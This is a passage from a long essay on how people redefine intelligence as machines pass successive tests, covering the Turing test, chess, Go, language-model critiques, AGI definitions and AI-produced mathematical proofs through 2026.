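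The explanation that fits the most cases is that lawmakers and courts protected animals when doing so required little sacrifice. Governments ended experiments that scientists had already abandoned or no longer needed, but still allowed experiments on the monkeys that laboratories wanted. They recognised lobsters as sentient without placing new limits on restaurants. The New York judges who ruled against the elephant Happy gave the consequences of ruling for her as one of their reasons. The largest exception may be the European Union's 1999 ban on barren battery cages for hens, which was expensive for farmers, though they had more than twelve years to comply and could keep selling eggs.

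The effects of cost and sympathy are also hard to separate, because public disapproval is one reason laboratories stop using an animal, and a ban then costs little. Still, low cost can't explain why Parliament added crabs to the bill but not insects, which would have cost just as little under an Act of this kind. Evidence seems to have influenced which animals lawmakers would consider, while cost had more effect on what they were willing to do for them.

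## Machines that play games and hold conversations, 1950 to 2026

Engineers can build a machine to pass a particular test for a human trait, whereas biologists have to study the animals they find. A machine may therefore pass such a test much sooner than an animal would, and may do so without having the trait.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He conceded that a machine might lose because it thought in a way quite unlike ours, but said this would not matter if a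 machine could play the game well.

Turing expected people to reply that a machine would never be able to do some particular thing, X. His examples included being kind, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noted that people seldom supported these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one job. He also thought many of the claims were disguised arguments about consciousness. Explaining how a machine might do X would make little impression, he wrote, because people would find any mechanical method "really rather base".

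Another objection, which Turing called "heads in the sand," was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He thought most people who considered the matter felt this way, especially intellectuals, who value thinking most. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation, and doubted that they would be interested in any criterion for whether machines think.

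Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. By the end of the century, he wrote, "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing's first prediction came true late. A typical home computer had about 10⁹ bits of memory by 2000, but no program played the imitation game as well as he had predicted. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, which meets Turing's figure, though the boy's supposed age and nationality excused many bad answers. The first convincing result came in 2025. Llama 3.1, one of the models that succeeded then, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing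 had expected.

The second prediction was half right. The historian of AI Pamela McCorduck wrote that heated debate over whether machines think continued through the 1980s, until the answer was "Of course". Chatbots now display the word "thinking" while they work on an answer, and few users object. But anyone who seriously says that machines think can still expect an argument, and a critic in The American Scholar still insists that computers do not think. A poll would be a good way to test this prediction, although Turing had called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines think.

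### Whatever machines haven't done yet

In about 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Most people know a different version, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler gives the correct wording in *CV*, a page on his website. The familiar version is about a research field that gets no credit for its successes, but Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence. For them, he explained, whatever a machine "or an animal" can do must be something other than intelligence. Roger Fouts made much the same complaint about apes and language.

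In McCorduck's version, which Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) reproduces, whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "That's not thinking." People often call this pattern the AI effect, though psychologists have since given that name to a narrower experimental finding. McCorduck was describing dismissal, while Tesler was describing endless redefinition. Neither remark establishes whether the critics were being unfair, because someone who never believed that checkers required thought could say so after a computer won without changing their standard.

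### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. When that failed, experts became more cautious. In 1984 a panel could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way," as Scientific American (1990) reported. Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

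Hofstadter went further in 1979, speculating that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match, then won the rematch in May 1997 without having general intelligence. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?"

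After the first match, Hofstadter told a New York Times reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared this to discovering that you can fly without flapping your wings. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reports that he had once ranked chess with musical composition and literature as a creative pursuit. He now ranked music and literature above chess because they deal with mortality, resignation and joy, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

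This replacement came after the event, but it was well founded. Hofstadter had treated chess as a sign of intelligence because he believed that no person or machine could play it supremely well without general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted that belief, which removed his reason for using chess as a test. Davis thought that Hofstadter was wrong about chess but right that it is important to be able to step back from a problem, since Kasparov had won in 1996 by working out where the machine was weak.

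A machine could also meet Hofstadter's new criterion, and he kept it when machines came closer to doing so. In a 2023 interview, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed chess, Go, translation and "even writing poetry" among the achievements that had made his core beliefs collapse. He found it terrifying, and in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* he told Horgan (2025) that he was still very frightened.

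Others accepted Deep Blue as intelligent at once. Simon said he would call what it did thinking, because it could recognise and discard useless possibilities as people do. Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called a pawn sacrifice in the first game his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. But *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) reports that IBM's website said Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, apparently because the company took the term to mean simulating human thought.

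The philosopher John Searle called chess a trivial game and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. During the 1997 match, the computer scientist David Gelernter wrote in *How Hard Is Chess* that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. He thought computers might one day imitate any human behaviour, even fluent poetry, and said in advance that this would not change his view. He therefore cannot be accused of changing his standard later. But no performance in chess or anything else could meet that standard, because his claim is about whether machines have an inner life.

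The forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed the ability to write fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*.

### AlphaGo in Korea

Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and even experts can find it hard to tell who is ahead. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times ran an article presenting Go as the better test of a computer. An astrophysicist who played the game told the newspaper that a machine might need a hundred years or more to beat the best humans.

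In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Engineers had trained its neural networks on human games and then on games against itself, so it relied less on sheer calculation than Deep Blue had. In the second game it made a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake.

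For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Changhoon Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University interviewed 22 people during the AlphaGo match. The participants spoke of AlphaGo in human terms but regarded it as alien. Many saw the match as a confrontation between people and machines and connected it with fears they already had from films and the news. Twenty-two interviews can't show how common these reactions were in Korea, and they give little evidence of whether people changed their idea of intelligence. But the participants don't seem to have dismissed AlphaGo, since people who thought it was only a calculator would have had less to fear.

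Korea's national Go association awarded AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, its highest rank, and the Korean government soon promised about a trillion won for AI research. According to the Computer History Museum, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the match a "Sputnik moment" for China that led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

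Other professionals kept playing and got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players. Professionals who learn from a program accept it as a source of knowledge about Go, whether or not they think it has a mind.

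Go programs had a strange weakness, however. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of AlphaGo's strongest successors, and it won more than 97 percent of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to overlook the danger to a large encircled group of stones. A good amateur then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo could beat any human who played normally, but it missed a threat that an ordinary player would have noticed. Critics who say that such programs don't fully understand Go can cite these games as evidence.

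### Passing the Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published the results of a test close to Turing's design. An interrogator spent five minutes chatting by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research service.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
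|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, with basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with basic instructions | 21% |

Researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. With those instructions, interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the real humans. They identified it correctly only 27 percent of the time, so it did far better than Turing had predicted. In an earlier experiment, where each interrogator talked to only one partner, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real humans 67 percent.

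Well-known philosophers had rejected the Turing test by the early 1980s. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. A year later Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up each one as needed. In 1995 the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test was harming AI research. The neuroscientist Giorgio Gilestro complains in *The Mimicry Trap* that critics discarded the test as soon as a machine had passed it, and some commentators did say in 2025 that it measures how gullible people are. People who already agreed with the earlier critics did not change their position that year, but anyone who had praised the test until then should explain why they dropped it.

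Gilestro also answers the older objections. Block's table would be larger than the observable universe, so no machine that passes a demanding test can be using one. And no single part of the brain understands language, so the man in Searle's room may fail to understand Chinese while the whole system understands it. Searle had already replied to this argument that the man could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Counting how many interrogators a machine fools cannot settle whether that conclusion follows, because the dispute is about understanding.

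The table gives some support to both sides. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the character, so a low score may show only that nobody had told the model to act like a person. But a 1960s program that rearranges the user's words scored about as well as GPT-4o, which suggests that five minutes of chat is a weak test. Jones and Bergen thought the result mattered because a machine that people cannot tell from a person can stand in for one. They did not claim to have proved that the models are intelligent.

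### "Just" predicting the next word

Engineers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave critics their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In their view, a model stitches together bits of language according to how often they have occurred together, "without any reference to meaning", and readers credit the machine with meaning they supplied themselves.

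Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning a year earlier. They held that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, so a system that has seen only words has nothing to learn meaning from. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of the two people. Then the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot help.

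Bender and Koller's argument predicted a failure that anyone could test for. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, its answers were useless. Later models give usable advice. A defender of the argument can reply that these models, unlike the octopus, were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks and are repeating it. But a defender who says this concedes that text can teach a system more about the world than the octopus story allowed.

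In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in The New York Times that language models can't be a guide to human language, because they would learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small models on English and on scrambled versions with rules that no human language has. The models learned English more easily. Gilestro treats the essay as untestable, which is unfair to this part of it. Gilestro has a better case against the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that language models have agency but no intelligence, because they work on the form of a text and not its meaning. If correct answers, explanations and successful conversations are all treated as only more work on form, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view.

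The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Justaism" for the habit of saying that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), he asks why nobody adds that a person is just a bundle of neurons and synapses. The comparison shows that a low-level description doesn't rule out understanding at a higher level, but it doesn't show that a language model understands anything. The word "just" is sometimes informative, as when a program just looks up memorised sums and so cannot add.

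Millière and Rathkopf make this point more precisely with the term *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it doesn't work the way people do. A model might add numbers by a method that no person uses, but if the method works for new numbers, the model can add. The two also describe *auxiliary oversight*, the bias of taking every failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else may have caused the failure. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill, which a speaker who knows the grammar can lack.

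It is sometimes unclear whether a model fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because something else gets in the way. Models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?", but they did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues argued in reply that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Experimenters can keep testing this explanation by giving models a way to count.

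### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls the general pattern behind such dismissals the mimicry trap. People define "genuine" intelligence so that certain beings cannot qualify, then dismiss anything those beings achieve as imitation. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Printers there had doubted that she could have written them, so eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still refused to regard her as a poet. Gilestro compares people who attributed her skill to her access to her owners' library with critics who attribute a model's answers to its training data, though nobody discounts a human expert for having read books.

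He limits his argument to intelligence and leaves consciousness aside. He also acknowledges that Wheatley was a human being whose intelligence people denied to justify enslaving her, whereas the moral status of language models is uncertain. Misjudging a language model would be mainly an intellectual mistake, while misjudging her was also a moral failing.

Even within those limits, the example fits his theory imperfectly. Jefferson's remark, which he quotes, that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism" sounds like a claim that they were bad, not that they were good imitations. The evidence also differs. Everyone knew that Wheatley was a human being who had learned English as other people do, so her poems were strong evidence that she had a poet's abilities. Engineers train a language model to produce text like that written by people, so we would expect it to sound intelligent whether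 or not it works as we do. Sounding intelligent is therefore weaker evidence in the model's case, though this doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

Gilestro argues that Llama 3.1 70B must have extracted general patterns because it is too small to have stored all its training text. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates the text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. This rules out a complete lookup table, but a model of that size can still memorise the answer to a particular exam question. He calls the suspicion of memorised answers "unfalsifiable by design", but it is fair when the critic says how to check it, and he himself describes researchers who looked for signs of memorisation when a model solved some open mathematical problems.

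### False summits

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, defends people who change their criteria by comparing them to a climber who reaches what looked like the top of a mountain and then sees a higher peak behind it. The climber was not being dishonest about where the top was. Similarly, an ability that once seemed enough for "reasoning" or "friendship" may look insufficient when a machine has it, because nobody had previously seen that ability without the others that accompany it in people.

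The essay gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. The class asked why a text-only relationship with an AI shouldn't count as friendship, when people have had real friendships through text alone. A student who had such friends realised they had all assumed that if one of them travelled near another, the two would meet. It would hurt to discover that a friend had been a short drive away and hadn't got in touch. The student had never needed to mention this assumption before chatbots existed. It also explains something about friendships between people, so it is useful for more than excluding machines.

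Old tests such as chess have also failed for a simpler reason. People took passing them as a sign of some wider ability because the two go together in humans. Someone who plays excellent chess can tell you what checkmate is, and someone who passes a law exam can probably remember a client's name the next day. If a machine can pass a test without having the wider ability, relying on the test would lead us to expect things of the machine that it can't do.

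But such an excuse is always available, so the essay uses a distinction from Imre Lakatos. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune there. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate results that contradict it. The essay counts the work of the researcher François Chollet as progressive. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, to measure it. The best models of the time scored about 5 percent. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent. A harder version followed in 2025. In a third, released in March 2026, a player has to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal. Two leading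 models that spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 0.5 percent on it.

New versions could keep appearing forever, but Chollet has said when he would stop. In December 2024 he wrote that we will know general AI has arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The condition is demanding, but a machine could meet it, and he stated it before any had.

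### Has general intelligence arrived?

In about 2006, people began to use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to distinguish the systems they hoped to build from programs that did a single job, such as filtering spam. The policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, thinks the term worked well while such systems were far off. Today's best systems have "surpassed some people's definitions of AGI, while falling well short of others'".

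Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI was already here. They defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability across many fields. They cited as evidence AI's performance on the Turing test and in olympiad mathematics, and its help with research. They did not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. This is a fair point, and similar to William McGrew's about algebra and soufflés. A month earlier, the investment firm Sequoia Capital had also announced that AGI had arrived, defining it as the ability to figure things out.

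In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AGI should match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult in ten areas, which they took from a long-established theory of human intelligence. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

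The first of the three tests is whether people stated a criterion before anything met the old one. OpenAI's standard passes easily. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs after a machine had passed the Turing test, but their demand for lasting memory is not new, since Turing's 1950 list included "learn from experience". Sequoia does worst here, because it chose its definition when the systems that would meet it already existed. A definition can be made easier to meet as well as harder, and a firm that invests in AI companies has a reason to make it easier.

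Most of these criteria also have a justification that does not depend on which machines they exclude. A new employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would never grow into the job, however brilliant, even if no one had built a language model. OpenAI's standard marks the point at which paid work would change most. Chen and colleagues argue that we should not ask more of a machine than of a person whose intelligence nobody doubts. A machine could meet all of these standards, so they pass the third test as well. The demand for "real" understanding passes it only if the person making the demand can describe something a machine might do to satisfy it.

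So careful people on both sides pass the tests and still disagree, because they want the word "general" to cover different abilities. In such a case, one group can reasonably accept a machine that another reasonably refuses to accept. The choice of definition can still have large consequences. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that it had.

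## Machines that prove theorems and make discoveries, 1976 to 2026

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1852. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer checked that a still smaller map would then also need five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. The checks took about 1,200 hours.

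Many mathematicians were uneasy about the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Some objected that no person could check all the cases, so everyone had to trust a machine. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof", which until then had been something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. Others complained that even a reader who trusted every check would not learn why four colours suffice. The mathematician Paul Halmos compared relying on the proof to consulting an oracle.

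Formal proofs later addressed the complaint about trust. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem in 2005. In 1998 Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain of his proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales therefore wanted a formal proof, which he and a large team finished in 2014.

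Formalizing a proof does not address the complaint that it explains too little. Critics made that complaint before machines contributed any mathematical ideas, about Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, in which the two men supplied the ideas and the computer did the tedious work.

### Thurston's criterion

The Fields medallist William Thurston discussed the controversy over the four-colour theorem in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought few people had really doubted the theorem, and that the controversy showed how much mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that its conclusion is true. He held that their real accomplishment is to advance human understanding of mathematics. In 2010 he put it more bluntly on a web forum, writing, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis (2026)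 uses the quotation as an epigraph in *The fall of the theorem economy*.

This criterion easily passes the test of timing, since Thurston stated it some thirty years before a machine proved anything hard on its own. He also had a reason for it unrelated to machines. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. He came to think he had served the subject badly by proving theorems without spreading the understanding behind them.

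Whether a machine could meet the criterion depends on how we read it. If mathematics is whatever increases people's understanding, a machine can do it by explaining things well, and we could test this by seeing whether its readers go on to solve related problems. If only a person's own struggle counts, no machine can qualify. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student who opposes the use of language models, proposes that "mathematician" should mean someone who strives to understand human understanding of mathematics, but nothing in this definition excludes a language model.

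The profession had not followed Thurston's standard, however. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that exposition is work for "second-rate minds", and Bessis, who quotes him, says the best jobs still went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) admits that mathematicians had never clearly worked out their fundamental purpose. A hiring committee that had counted theorems until 2026 would be changing its position if it then appealed to Thurston, unlike a mathematician who had always agreed with him.

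### From olympiad medals to open problems

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored at silver-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. According to Vatter in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, they solved five of the six problems and failed the hardest, as almost every human contestant did. Vatter reports that this score tied them for 27th place.

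Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned that July against reading too much into the medals. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while research takes months or years. He allowed that the obstacles might fall soon, and the proof came sixteen months later.

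David Bessis, who had given up mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, came much closer. In April 2026 he described a "nuclear scenario" in which, a year later, an AI lab would spend a few billion dollars' worth of computing on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a two-million-line proof that only a computer could check. He urged mathematicians to decide what they would say about it and start saying it at once, in effect asking them to state their criteria before a machine met the old ones. He thought proving theorems had never been the hard part. One of his best results was shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions, but he first had to sense that such a result should exist and find the concepts to express it.

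In May 2026 the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers reported a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours. He judged that it would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). On 21 May, Castelvecchi wrote in *Nature* that the systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026).

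That month an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians expected a known arrangement to be nearly the best possible. The model found a better one using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. A group that included Gowers checked and simplified its proof. "Rehashing" describes this result poorly, although the techniques were not new.

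In July Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The conjecture was more than a century old, and anyone with some training can check the counterexample by hand. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem (Willison 2026). Goldberg had not believed that models could solve major problems until she saw it for herself at the end of July.

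### Three judgments in August

OpenAI invited leading mathematicians to its offices that month to discuss the future of their profession. The organisers asked them to assume that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagined how progress might stall anyway. If universities go on rewarding papers, he suggested, people will have models produce papers that nobody reads, and no new generation will learn to understand them. He said this was not a prediction. By September, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he was assuming that AI would soon be robustly superhuman at mathematics.

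On 12 August Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive" but doubted that models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would produce far more results. He also observed that nearly all the most famous problems models had solved were settled by counterexamples rather than proofs. As a further sign to watch for, he suggested proofs by methods that are new and surprising but come to seem natural in hindsight (quoted in Hacker News, 2026), though he admitted that it was hard to say exactly what would qualify.

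On 28 August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi went further in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, writing that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They sorted the year's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and said none had required an extensive new theory. They thought a number theorist who had set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded. They also noted that Anthropic had just published an attempt by its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which illustrated the limits of such systems as well as their power. But they were confident that models would someday have the kind of creativity that new theories require, and guessed it would be sooner rather than later.

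### The autumn of 2026

On 4 September Anthropic announced that a model had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been working on a formal proof by another route, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Baker (2026) complained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that every time he had a blog post on the subject ready, something massive happened.

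Mathematicians organised quickly. More than 100 launched the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September. Two days later, a group of Fields medallists published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematics, in which they called solving problems a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. The declaration had 8,000 signatures by late September. On 1 October, Buzzard wrote in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) that his colleagues were showing the first four of the five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining and depression) in abundance, though he himself was excited.

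On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Gowers had treated the lack of a flood of results as evidence that the models fell short, and the flood came within eight weeks. This removed his evidence, but it could not prove that the models surpassed people at everything, since a machine might produce hundreds of results of only a few kinds.

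On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This amounts to a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof had about 17 million lines and would have filled more than 250,000 pages if written out for people to read.

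Few had expected it so soon. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis recalls guessing 2027 or 2028 while preparing a talk he gave two days before the announcement. Of 763 people who answered his online poll, 40 percent expected an AI proof by the end of 2027.

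### What a Lean check establishes

Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Eight days before its release, Buzzard had explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to interpret the claim that Lean has checked a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied his four criteria within a day:

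1. The formal statement must say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. It already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had vetted it.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. The proof must be valid and not exploit a fault in Lean. Several checkers, written in different languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

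Each of these matters in practice. Developers had dealt with a fault in Lean's core only that summer, and OpenAI's October release often fell short on the third point. About 45 percent of its papers came with Lean code, but theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Because of a sign error, OpenAI retracted three of the papers that had no code.

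When a proof checker accepts a language model's proof, critics can't dismiss the proof as plausible nonsense. Critics of language models have long argued that the output only looks meaningful because readers supply the meaning, but a proof checker supplies none, so the reasoning must be in the proof. If nobody had answered the question before, the model can't have memorised the answer either. Critics can still say that the machine isn't conscious or doesn't understand what it proved.

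On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written by hand. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People could in principle survey Masullo's proof, but they had better reason to trust the proof checked in Lean, even though they could not survey it.

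The old complaint that a machine's proof explains nothing applies more strongly to Alpöge's proof than to that of the four-colour theorem, because people did not supply all the ideas in Alpöge's. But the complaint may not apply for long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the code independently and drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, though the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. A version of the Lean proof with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November.

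### Sorting the reactions

On 9 October the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, granted that OpenAI's results were an achievement. But he argued that mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules and "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that apply them. He wrote that the other sciences need contact with a messy physical world, which AI handles badly.

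On 29 October, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasted two models of progress in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*. She described a "checklist" model, in which mathematicians work through a list of major problems, and a "generative encounter" model, in which mathematics is open-ended and its development depends partly on what people want from it. On 30 November, Christina Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, called the Riemann proof the clearest demonstration yet of language models' reasoning abilities. Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI.

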